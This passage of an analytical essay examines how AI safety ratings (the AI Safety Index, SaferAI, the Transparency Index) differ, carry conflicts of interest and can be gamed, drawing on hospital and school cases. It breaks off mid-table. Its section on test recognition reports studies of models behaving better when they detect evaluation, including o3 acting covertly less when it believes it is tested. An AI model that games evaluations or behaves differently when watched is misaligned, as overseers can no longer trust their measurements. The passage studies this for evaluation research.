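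The main reason is that the ratings differ in scope. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for commitments in its framework, especially its detailed scenarios of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and its plans for monitoring models after release. They marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute also considered work outside the companies' frameworks, such as safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind has done more than Meta.

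But scope cannot be the whole explanation. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel also graded frameworks separately, as one of its six domains, under the same four headings as SaferAI. It gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. Both raters judged much the same kind of text at about the same time, so their scorers must have valued its contents differently. SaferAI's scorers followed a checklist of 65 criteria, while the panel's gave a single letter for the whole domain.

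Weights also matter when scores are this close. In SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind beat Meta by seven points on treating risks, and Meta was ahead in the other three groups. Google DeepMind would lead overall if risk treatment counted for about a third of the total instead of a quarter. Meta's one-point lead therefore means little, but the 15-point gap at AI Lab Watch reflects a real disagreement about what a rater should look at.

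Stelling and colleagues say that such ratings complement each other because they measure different things. This is a fair defence if readers know what each one measures, but the names do not always make that clear. On December 1, *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced another "Safety Index". This index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, using four public tests and a new one that applies common tricks for getting around refusals. A developer could do well on it without having a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework.

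### When agreement is worth less

Despite the dispute over Meta, the panel and SaferAI mostly agree about frameworks. Both rated five developers with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues put nine of the ten possible pairs in the same order as the July panel did.

The panel used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be if they had worked separately. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a passage in OpenAI's framework, or thought an unimportant feature was important, the panel could easily have made the same mistake.

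A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each of two raters has an 80% chance of putting a pair of developers in the right order, and that neither order is more likely beforehand. If they work independently and agree, the chance that they are right is

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

Now suppose that half the time the second rater ends up with the first one's answer, right or wrong, because they share evidence. If the two agree, the order is then about 86% likely to be right. If the second rater always does this, agreement adds nothing and the chance stays at 80%. The real figure for the panel and SaferAI is unknown, but the panel assigned its own grades and sometimes reached different conclusions, so their agreement is some evidence that the order is right.

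The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose team gathers its own evidence, gives better support for Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, as well as some that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions were a programme that pays people for finding flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting users' data. Anthropic would therefore have ranked ahead under almost any weighting of the indicators. This supports only one part of the AI Safety Index's ranking, since a company can be open about practices that are not very safe.

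### New methods that look like new conduct

Raters improve their methods from one edition to the next, which can make it look as if the developers have changed. In its first edition, in 2024, SaferAI assessed everything a developer had published, including research papers and model cards. Since 2025, it has assessed only safety frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues give good reasons for the change. A framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company tried once. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended testing for unexpected dangers in a 2022 paper, but if its framework does not mention this testing, it is unclear whether the company still does it. Large developers also publish more research, which gave them an advantage under the old rules. The new rules are probably fairer, but a developer whose best evidence was in its research papers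 could have lost marks between the two editions without doing anything differently. Stelling and colleagues say they now keep their method fixed so that people can compare scores over time.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has changed its method twice. In 2023 its team used only information that was already public. In 2024 it asked developers to submit reports, and the average score rose by 21 points. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to this change, because the reports contained new information that affected about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. The public learned more, but the developers might have disclosed just as much in 2023 if asked.

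For 2025, the team rewrote the indicators and scored a different set of companies, and the average fell 17 points to 41. Four of the 13 companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, were new to the index and averaged about 22. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so their arrival explains about eight of the 17 points. The harder indicators explain some of the rest, but measuring how much would require scoring the old disclosures by the new rules.

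Changes in individual companies' scores are more useful, because all the companies were scored on the same new indicators. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral did not submit a report in 2025, which may have lowered its score, but Anthropic didn't submit one either and lost only 5 points. Meta submitted one and still lost half its score. The new indicators probably don't explain all of that loss, because Amazon and Google lost so little.

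The Future of Life Institute tries to avoid this problem by keeping most of its indicators the same from one edition to the next, but grades can change even when the indicators don't. In Governance and Accountability, Z.ai and DeepSeek both fell from a D to an F, although the grading sheets in both editions describe each as an ordinary for-profit company with no public whistleblowing policy and give each a policy-quality score of 0.0. The panel seems to have judged the same facts more strictly. That may be justified, because having no policy is harder to excuse after California's law on whistleblowers at AI companies took effect in January 2026. Even so, the lower grades are not evidence that either company became less accountable.

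### The fall of xAI

xAI's drop from fourth place to seventh attracted more attention than either of those grades. There are at least four possible explanations. xAI may have behaved worse, the panel may have become stricter, the institute added two indicators, and xAI stopped answering the survey. The domain grades cannot settle the matter, but they do limit how much each explanation can account for.

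| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Effect on the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D- | −0.10 to 0 |
| Current Harms | F | F | −0.12 to +0.12 |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D | −0.12 to 0 |
| Existential Safety | F | F | −0.12 to +0.12 |
| Governance and Accountability | D | F | −0.22 to −0.05 |
| Information Sharing | C | D | −0.22 to −0.12 |

The last column gives the smallest and largest changes that the letters allow. The six changes must add up to xAI's overall fall of 0.52 points.

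Both new indicators were in Current Harms, where xAI already had an F in December, so they can have lowered its overall score by at most 0.12. They may have affected its place more than its score, because in the same domain Z.ai rose from a D to a C- and Alibaba Cloud from a D+ to a C-. Without those gains, the two would have scored roughly 0.76 and 0.80, probably still ahead of xAI's 0.65, but not by much.

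The same limit applies to the most disturbing complaint about xAI's conduct, that people used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Reviewers raised it under Current Harms, where xAI's score was already so low that it could barely fall further. Any scale with a bottom grade has this weakness, because a company that already has an F can behave much worse with little effect on its score.

Between a third and five-sixths of xAI's fall came from Governance and Information Sharing. If the ten Information Sharing indicators counted equally, going from an A to an F on the survey would take 0.4 points off the domain score, but xAI lost at least 0.7. The missing answers may have lowered its scores elsewhere too. For the quality of its whistleblowing policy, though, the staff reused what xAI had told them for the December edition. They changed their scores on six of the 29 items, for example lowering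 anonymous reporting from 5 to 0 and raising confidentiality from 0 to 4, but the average was 1.0 both times.

Three other developers offer a rough comparison. DeepSeek answered neither survey and fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI, so a score could fall this much without a change in cooperation. Alibaba Cloud also answered neither and fell by 0.11, while Z.ai answered both and fell by 0.24. The three fell by 0.30 on average, which leaves 0.22 of xAI's fall specific to xAI. Three companies with such different results are a poor control group, but they make it doubtful that xAI's own actions caused the whole drop.

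Meta, by contrast, had not answered the December survey but did answer the next one, and its overall score rose by 0.22. The score for its whistleblowing policy rose from 2.2 to 4.7, partly because the staff now had its answers to work from. The Future of Life Institute summarises the two cases as "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates". That may well be true, but of the companies in both editions, only these two changed whether they answered the survey, and the institute omits this from its headline.

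### The raters' own interests

Rewarding developers for answering the survey also raises a question about independence, because the institute is grading them on their cooperation with it. Another Information Sharing indicator is whether a developer has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, an open letter calling for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute itself organised the letter. The institute's newsletter invited readers to sign it. The grading sheet's description of the indicator mentions a broad coalition of supporters but not who organised the letter.

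Two of the 37 indicators therefore reward developers for supporting the rater's own projects. This has little effect on the top of the ranking, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all answered the survey, and at each company a few employees but no leaders signed the letter. The effect may be larger lower down, where Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the letter, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. If the ten Information Sharing indicators counted equally, the difference between an A and an F on both indicators would change the overall score by 8/60 ≈ 0.13 points.

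The survey indicator is easier to defend than the letter. Answering detailed questions from outsiders is a form of openness, and the institute publishes the replies. Whether to ban superintelligence, however, is a contested policy question. Someone who believes that careful developers should build it before careless ones do could take safety very seriously and still refuse to sign. The institute could reply that a rater has to take some view of what safety requires, and that a company's position on the most dangerous technology it might build is relevant. That is true, but the reply is less persuasive because the letter is the institute's own.

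The choice of reviewers raises a milder version of the same concern. The institute says it picked them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Several have spent years warning about extreme risks, including David Krueger, who initiated a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. People who know enough to grade a plan for controlling advanced AI have usually formed opinions about the danger, so it would be hard to assemble a panel with no such opinions. But equally qualified sceptics might give different grades, particularly in Existential Safety.

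SaferAI is more directly connected to one company it rates, G42. It helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third of twelve, above those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role twice. G42 ranks third because of its governance score of 38%, second only to Anthropic's 49%. On the other three groups of criteria alone, it would rank fifth.

SaferAI may have graded G42 fairly. It believes that a good framework should contain certain things, so a company that took its advice would naturally include more of them, and G42's framework may really have improved as a result. Even so, a high mark mainly shows that G42 followed SaferAI's advice. The Future of Life Institute does not grade G42, so its panel provides no second opinion.

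The Transparency Index also had a potential conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, who co-led the 2025 edition, joined Google that October. Wan and colleagues report that the team had finalised all the scores before then, that he took no further part, and that a colleague independently reviewed his work. Google ranked in the middle, and its score had fallen since 2024, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

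These disclosures help most when readers can also inspect the scoring. SaferAI publishes its scores, so readers can check whether it was too generous to G42. But they can't tell whether a signature on the institute's letter put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud, because the reviewers never had to say how much the letter counted.

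## How a score can rise without safety rising

Developers can plan around a rater's indicators, because the indicators are public and most stay the same between editions. The Future of Life Institute gives each company a list of ways to raise its next AI Safety Index score "with relatively modest effort". DeepSeek's list includes publishing a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. If those two documents raised its grades in both Safety Frameworks and Governance from an F to the lowest D+ (1.3 points), its overall score would rise from 0.47 to between 0.67 and 0.90. DeepSeek would then rank above xAI and perhaps Z.ai, even if it never acted on either document.

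*Gaming* means raising a score without a matching improvement in what it stands for. Whether DeepSeek's higher grade counts as gaming depends on whether the company acts on the documents. The idea is close to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British governments' use of the money supply to control inflation, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control, because people change their behaviour.

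Hospitals, schools and universities have gamed their ratings mainly by moving effort from unmeasured to measured work, aiming just above a threshold, changing who or what is counted, and reporting false figures.

### Moving effort to measured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who has several tasks and an employer who can measure the results of only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes the employee work harder on it, partly by neglecting the others.

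Suppose a developer has ten people working on safety. Some test models for dangerous abilities, which the AI Safety Index scores. The others protect model weights from theft, which the Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess. With t people on testing and s on security,

score = √t

safety = √t + √s

Because of the square roots, each extra person on a task adds less than the one before. A developer that cares only about safety would put five people on each task. If the rating makes a unit of testing worth three times as much to the developer as a unit of security, the developer will maximize 3√t + √s by putting nine people on testing and one on security.

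| | Testing | Security | Score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Rating, same staff | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Rating, a quarter more staff | 11.25 | 1.25 | 3.35 | 4.47 |

With the same staff, the score rises by 34% and safety falls by 11%. The last row shows that a rating can still improve safety if it leads the developer to spend more on safety overall. In this example, safety improves only if the developer increases its safety staff by more than a quarter.

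Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it. In extreme cases, a fixed salary works better than any bonus. Their result depends on the tasks competing for the same time and attention. If testing a model also taught the staff how to protect it, a reward for testing would improve security too.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this kind of gaming in English hospitals. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an underestimate. Other hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. A 2004 study cited in the paper found no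 relationship between the star ratings that included these targets and the quality of adult critical care.

Outsiders would find it hard to catch an AI developer doing the same, because they do not know how many people each developer assigns to security and could not tell if some were reassigned. Adding more indicators might not help much. Bevan and Hood infer from Holmström and Milgrom's model that a large set of poor measures distorts effort as surely as a small set of good ones.

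### Aiming just above a threshold

The No Child Left Behind Act required schools to report the share of pupils who reached a pass mark. If the mark is 60, five extra points for a pupil on 57 add one pass, while five extra points for a pupil on 35 or 80 add none. A school that wants a better rating therefore has an incentive to concentrate on pupils just below the mark.

Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tested whether Chicago's schools did this in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, just after the law's introduction, with fifth-graders who had the same third-grade scores but had taken the test a year earlier, when less depended on the results. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, but the weakest pupils gained little or nothing. The same thing had happened after Chicago introduced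 a similar scheme in 1996. Where the pass mark was different, pupils at a different level gained, which suggests that teachers were concentrating on pupils close to the pass mark.

The pupils in the middle learned more, or at least did better on the test, so this was not fraud. But the pass rate overstated how much the whole school had improved.

Waiting-time targets had a similar effect. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and a study found that departures peaked right at the four-hour limit. Once a patient had waited longer than that, seeing them sooner no longer helped the hospital meet its target.

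AI ratings have thresholds at every letter grade, but the danger thresholds in safety frameworks matter more because developers write their own and can move them. xAI's draft framework included hacking thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded, and the final version left them out. There is no public evidence that xAI removed them for that reason, but their removal meant that the model no longer exceeded them.

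### Changing who or what counts

An institution can also raise its score by leaving out the cases that would lower it. In Florida, a suspended pupil might miss the state test, so schools had a reason to keep pupils with low scores away on test days. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), David Figlio examined more than 41,000 incidents in which schools had suspended two pupils for the same misbehaviour, and compared the punishments given to the lower-scoring and higher-scoring pupil.

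Education Week (2006) reported that in 60% of the incidents, one pupil got a longer suspension than the other. Lower-achieving pupils were suspended for an average of 2.35 days and higher-achieving pupils for 1.91. Schools punished lower-achieving pupils more harshly all year, perhaps because those pupils had worse disciplinary records. But past behaviour cannot easily explain why the gap grew substantially around the test, and only in the grades whose results counted. Jay Greene, another researcher on Florida's schools, accepted the finding but told Education Week that the effects were fairly small.

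Hospitals and ambulance services stretched the definitions of what they counted. England's ambulance target applied only to immediately life-threatening emergencies, known as "Category A" calls. Some services put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in this category and others more than 50%, a difference far too large to be explained by how ill people were. Hospitals had to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours of deciding to admit them, so some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Others left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Meanwhile, those ambulances could not respond to other calls.

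A developer can also decide what a claim such as "independent testing" covers. It could count testing by a firm that gets most of its income from the developer. The Future of Life Institute tried to address this in its 2026 survey by asking about each outside tester's financial ties to the developer, role in the developer's governance and commercial dependence on the developer.

### Reporting false figures

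The last kind of gaming is altering the reported results, which can raise a score without any change in the work itself. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of Category A calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services managed only 40%. After the target became important for star ratings in 2002–03, the worst reached nearly 70%, but inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times.

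The suspicious records had a spike in arrivals at eight minutes and a gap just after it, as if someone had rewritten times of eight to nine minutes. Accurate records show slightly fewer arrivals in each successive interval beyond six or seven minutes, with some random variation. If a service reached 680 of 1,000 patients in time and another 80 within the following minute, recording those 80 as on time would raise its figure from 68% to 76% and meet the target.

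In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Some patients may have misremembered or counted from a different moment, so false reporting by hospitals does not necessarily explain the whole 19-point gap. Honest mistakes also seem to have been much more common than fraud. Auditors who visited 41 hospital organisations in 2002 found errors in waiting-time data at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

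Teachers have also falsified results. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), analysed every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standardised test between 1993 and 2000. They reasoned that if a teacher corrects pupils' answer sheets, the class will make a large gain that disappears the next year, because the pupils have not learned anything. They ranked classes by their gains, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

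suspicion = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If a good teacher takes a class to 0.95 and the pupils make an average gain the year after, the class scores only 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

A disappearing gain could still be luck, so Jacob and Levitt also looked for strange patterns in the answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of difficult questions, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In ordinary classes, strange answers and disappearing gains were largely unrelated, but in a small group of classes they occurred together. They estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. When Chicago retested some classes under supervision, the suspected ones lost much of their gains and the others kept theirs.

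Teachers also cheated more when they had more to gain. After Chicago raised the stakes for low-achieving pupils in 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the others. If AI ratings start to affect contracts or regulation, evidence from earlier editions may therefore not reliably show how honest developers will be in later ones.

Heart surgeons in New York did not need to falsify any deaths, because the state's adjustment for illness gave them another option. In the earlier example, a hospital had 80 patients with a 1% chance of dying and 20 with a 6% chance, and three patients died. Suppose its staff now record ten of the low-risk patients as high-risk:

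expected deaths = 70 × 1% + 30 × 6% = 2.5

adjusted rate = (3 ÷ 2.5) × 1.56% = 1.87%

The adjusted death rate was 2.34% before, and the same three patients are still dead.

In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found signs that this had happened on a large scale. Between 1989 and 1991, the recorded share of New York's bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, and the share with congestive heart failure from 1.7% to 7.6%. Patients are unlikely to have become so much sicker in two years. Green and Wintfeld estimated that changes in recording accounted for about 41% of the fall in the state's adjusted death rate. But some of the new diagnoses may have been correct, because surgeons had little reason to record every illness before the state began publishing results.

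Universities supply much of the data for their own rankings. Columbia was second among national universities in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking published in 2021, and had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, used its public class directory to estimate that the true figure was between 62.7% and 66.9% (*An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, 2022). Columbia later admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods, and it published a new figure of 57.1%. The magazine removed Columbia from the ranking, then placed it 18th in the next edition.

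False figures harm a ranking more than random errors do, because they do not average out as the rater collects more data. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter warned that clever statistics cannot make up for data that someone may have manipulated. Thaddeus could detect Columbia's false reporting because he had a second source for the same number. Most survey answers about AI developers' internal practices have no public second source to check them against.

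### The cost of a point

How tempted a developer is to game an indicator depends partly on how much harder it is to deserve the point than to appear to deserve it.

| Indicator | Cost of earning it honestly | Cost of appearing to earn it | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text | Running tests, staffing oversight, sometimes delaying a release | Writing or copying a paragraph | Employees, and regulators where the law covers frameworks |
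| Signed pledge | Keeping the promise for years | A signature | Anyone who later checks |
| Survey answer | Having the practice in place | Ticking a box | Employees who read the published answers |
| Public safety benchmark | Making the model behave well with unfamiliar requests | Training on the questions or close copies | Researchers who write new questions |
| External test | Giving testers time and access, then fixing what they find | Choosing a lenient tester or supplying a special version | The tester, if free to publish |

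Changing the text of its safety framework is probably the easiest way for a developer to gain many points. Cohere is last in the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, with 8%, but could reach 54%, 20 points ahead of Anthropic, by copying its peers' best provisions. The largest gains would be in governance, where the typical developer scores 20% and the best provisions together would earn 75%. One of these provisions is for an executive officer in charge of risk. A developer can easily give somebody that title, but would find it much harder to let that person stop a profitable release.

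Developers are also supposed to improve their frameworks by copying, and Stelling and colleagues present the 54% as a goal they could reach now. California law makes empty promises somewhat riskier, because the state can fine a developer for violating its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation, particularly when a framework says the developer "may consider" a pause.

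A developer can raise its score by signing a pledge it does not intend to keep. Several of the AI Safety Index's Information Sharing indicators record voluntary commitments, including the one from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Whether a developer keeps its pledge becomes clear later, as it did when four developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Signing the EU's code requires more of a developer, because signatories have to give documents to a regulator.

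For survey answers, the risk of exposure may be the main cost of lying. A developer that cared only about money would bluff if

cost of bluffing + chance of exposure × cost of exposure < cost of the real practice

Suppose a proper internal monitoring system costs $2 million, a false answer claiming to have one costs nothing to write, and being caught would cost $10 million in lost business. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the false answer has an expected cost of $1 million, which is less than the cost of the system. If the chance were above 20%, building the system would be cheaper.

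The many low grades in the Future of Life Institute's July edition are some evidence against widespread false reporting by developers. None got more than a C+ for Risk Assessment, although any of them could have claimed extra outside testing in its survey answers. Four did not answer the survey, when they could have filled it with flattering claims. Developers may be honest, or they may fear that an employee would contradict them.

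### Benchmarks and leaderboards

The best-documented AI cases concern capability tests, where a high place brings publicity and customers. Arena, the leaderboard that the Future of Life Institute consults when it chooses which developers to grade, asks users to compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta announced that a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second. Meta had tuned this experimental version for conversation, and it differed from the one the public could download. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its own rules.

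*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena let some developers test many versions and publish only the result they liked. This raises the published score even if the versions are all equally good. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. The advantage shrinks if Arena then collects new votes on the chosen version.

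Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on data from Arena. They trained otherwise similar models with different amounts of this data, then measured how often each beat a reference model on a related test. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the one trained on a mix containing 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Adding Arena data did not improve results on a general knowledge test. Several of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but other researchers can repeat this kind of experiment.

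Test questions may also end up in models' training data by accident, since benchmarks are all over the internet. To measure this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems that matched a popular public test in style and difficulty (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models' accuracy was up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The most capable models showed little or no drop, so a famous public test is not always contaminated.

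None of these cases raised a grade in the AI Safety Index. But the same methods would work on public safety benchmarks, including the four in the index's Current Harms domain. A developer could train a model to refuse the dangerous requests in a published list without making it better at recognising dangerous requests in general. The equivalent of Chicago's supervised retest would be a set of requests that no developer had seen.

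### Models that recognise tests

Even new questions may not be enough if a model can distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from tests or real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an 83% chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing.

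The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published the same month, says that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found nothing seriously wrong in its preliminary tests. But because the model so often said it might be in a test, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

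Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo and OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding mistakes from its user. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model acted covertly less often when it believed it was being tested and more often when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, though probably not all of it.

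A simple calculation shows how recognition distorts a score. Suppose a model behaves badly 10% of the time in real use, but only 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of tests,

measured rate = q × 1% + (1 − q) × 10%

A model might behave badly 10% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but only 1% of the time in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers measure a rate of 8.2%. If a later version recognises 80% of tests, they measure 2.8%, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. The later version would also look safer than a rival that never recognises tests and behaves badly 5% of the time everywhere.

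Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar. Their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them on the road. Engineers had to write that software, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because developers train it on many artificial tasks and its training data includes text about AI testing. An honest developer can therefore publish a misleading result, and punishing companies for deception would not prevent this. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, so the problem could be worst for the developers at the top of the ranking.

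### When working to the test is harmless

Some people argue that working to the test does no harm if the test is good. If an exam draws unpredictable questions from the whole syllabus, the easiest way to pass is to learn the syllabus. Bevan had documented a lot of gaming, but still argued that the English targets had done more good than harm. *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009) credits them with real improvements in care.

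The argument holds for indicators that measure exactly what people want. If the aim is for the public to know which standing instructions steer a model, a developer that publishes the real instructions has achieved it, whatever its motives. The same is true of watermarks that outsiders can detect, and of rewards for people who find dangerous flaws, provided the developer pays them and fixes the flaws. The argument also holds fairly well for FAR.AI's measure of what an attacker must spend to break a model's safeguards, because a developer that wants a better result has to make attacks more expensive, at least the kinds that the testers try.

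This argument is much less convincing for framework text and pledges, because a developer can earn the point before it has done any of the work. It also fails for benchmarks with fixed public questions, and for tests of a model's honesty or obedience if the model can recognise them. It applies especially poorly to plans for controlling superhuman AI, which the index grades under Existential Safety, because nobody knows what a successful plan looks like and developers can only work towards what the reviewers find persuasive.

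Even an excellent test can draw effort away from something it does not cover. A developer might respond to FAR.AI's results by moving its best engineers from protecting model weights to improving filters. Its score would rise because the filters really had improved, but the weights would be easier to steal.

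## How rankings change what the ranked institutions do

A ranking that leads to some gaming could still be worth having if it also made institutions safer. Some hospitals and schools have improved after outsiders published their results. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) describes three ways that publishing results could lead to improvement.

Patients may move to better hospitals, which costs the worse ones money. This works only if patients see the ranking, understand it and are free to go elsewhere, and if enough of them leave for the hospital to notice.

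A hospital may also use the results itself. If the staff of a maternity ward learn that their patients bleed heavily more often than patients at similar hospitals, they may look for the cause. This can work even if the rater sends the results privately, as long as the staff didn't already know about the problem and can fix it.

Or managers may want to protect the hospital's reputation. This can work even if no patients leave, as long as managers believe that donors, doctors or neighbours will see the result and remember it.

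### An experiment with hospitals in Wisconsin

In 2001, a group of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, published a report on deaths and complications at 24 local hospitals. It appeared in the local newspaper, with the best hospitals listed first. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared these hospitals with the state's other 98 general hospitals, which they randomly assigned to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. They surveyed managers nine months later and checked the hospitals' results again after two years. Scores varied most in obstetrics, so most of the findings concern childbirth.

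| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low scorers working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers that no longer scored low two years later | 7 of 8 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 12 |

The last row shows why the comparison groups matter. Ten of the 27 low scorers outside the public report also improved, probably in part because some had scored low through bad luck that didn't recur. At that rate, we would expect about three of the eight low scorers in the public report to improve, but seven did. If publication made no difference, there would be about a 2% chance of seven or more of the improvements falling in that group.

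Managers acted on the report even though they doubted its validity. Those at the publicly rated hospitals rated its validity 2.1 on average on a five-point scale, lower than managers elsewhere did, and managers at the hospitals with the worst obstetric scores were the most sceptical.

Patients' choices probably had little to do with the improvement. Two years after publication, only 10% of the people who had come across the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital. Hibbard and colleagues also examined 2,234 hospital stays from the year before publication and the year after, and found no shift towards the better hospitals. The sample was too small to detect a small shift. If half the stays came from each year, a hospital with a tenth of the patients would have had to lose about a quarter of them for the change to be statistically significant. But patients who wanted to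 switch hospitals usually had to switch doctors too, because most local doctors worked with a single hospital.

Reputation is a better explanation. Before publication, 40% of residents surveyed could name a low-rated hospital when asked which ones made more mistakes. Among people who had come across the report, 63% could shortly afterwards and 46% could two years later. Managers of hospitals that scored low in the public report expected it to hurt their hospitals' public image but not their market share.

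A key weakness of the experiment is that the 24 hospitals in the public report were not chosen at random. The employers had been pressing them to improve for some time, which may have made them more ready to respond. The advantage of public over private reports also disappeared in a second analysis that gave large hospitals more weight, mainly because one large hospital in the public report got worse. The advantage returned when Hibbard and colleagues excluded that hospital, but they did so after seeing its result, and publication may simply have failed there.

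Other studies have found weaker effects. Cochrane's *Can the public release of performance data in health care…?* (Metcalfe and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 12 studies, four of them randomised trials. It concluded that publication may make little or no difference to which services patients use or how providers perform, but may slightly improve some patient outcomes. The reviewers had low confidence in all these conclusions because the studies varied widely and their results conflicted.

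Some of the disagreement may come from how people run the schemes. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) interviewed hospitals and employers in eleven American communities where employers had created a hospital report card. Some led to improvements. Others did less because hospitals and employers argued over the methods, the goals and whether to publish at all.

### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

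The longest-running dispute is about whether publishing death rates after bypass surgery saved lives. New York began publishing them in December 1990 and Pennsylvania in November 1992.

The early results looked excellent. Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's death rate, adjusted for how sick patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that between 1987 and 1992, unadjusted deaths among older patients within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally.

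Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that surgeons were turning away the patients most likely to die. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had made them accept only healthier candidates. Death rates among surgical patients cannot show what happened to the people surgeons refused.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a state has 1,000 heart patients, 200 of them very sick. The other 800 have a 2% chance of dying whether or not they have surgery. The very sick have a 20% chance of dying without surgery and a 10% chance with it.

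| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on less sick patients | 200 | 250 |
| Operations on very sick patients | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths among those who had surgery | 14 of 300 (4.7%) | 10 of 300 (3.3%) |
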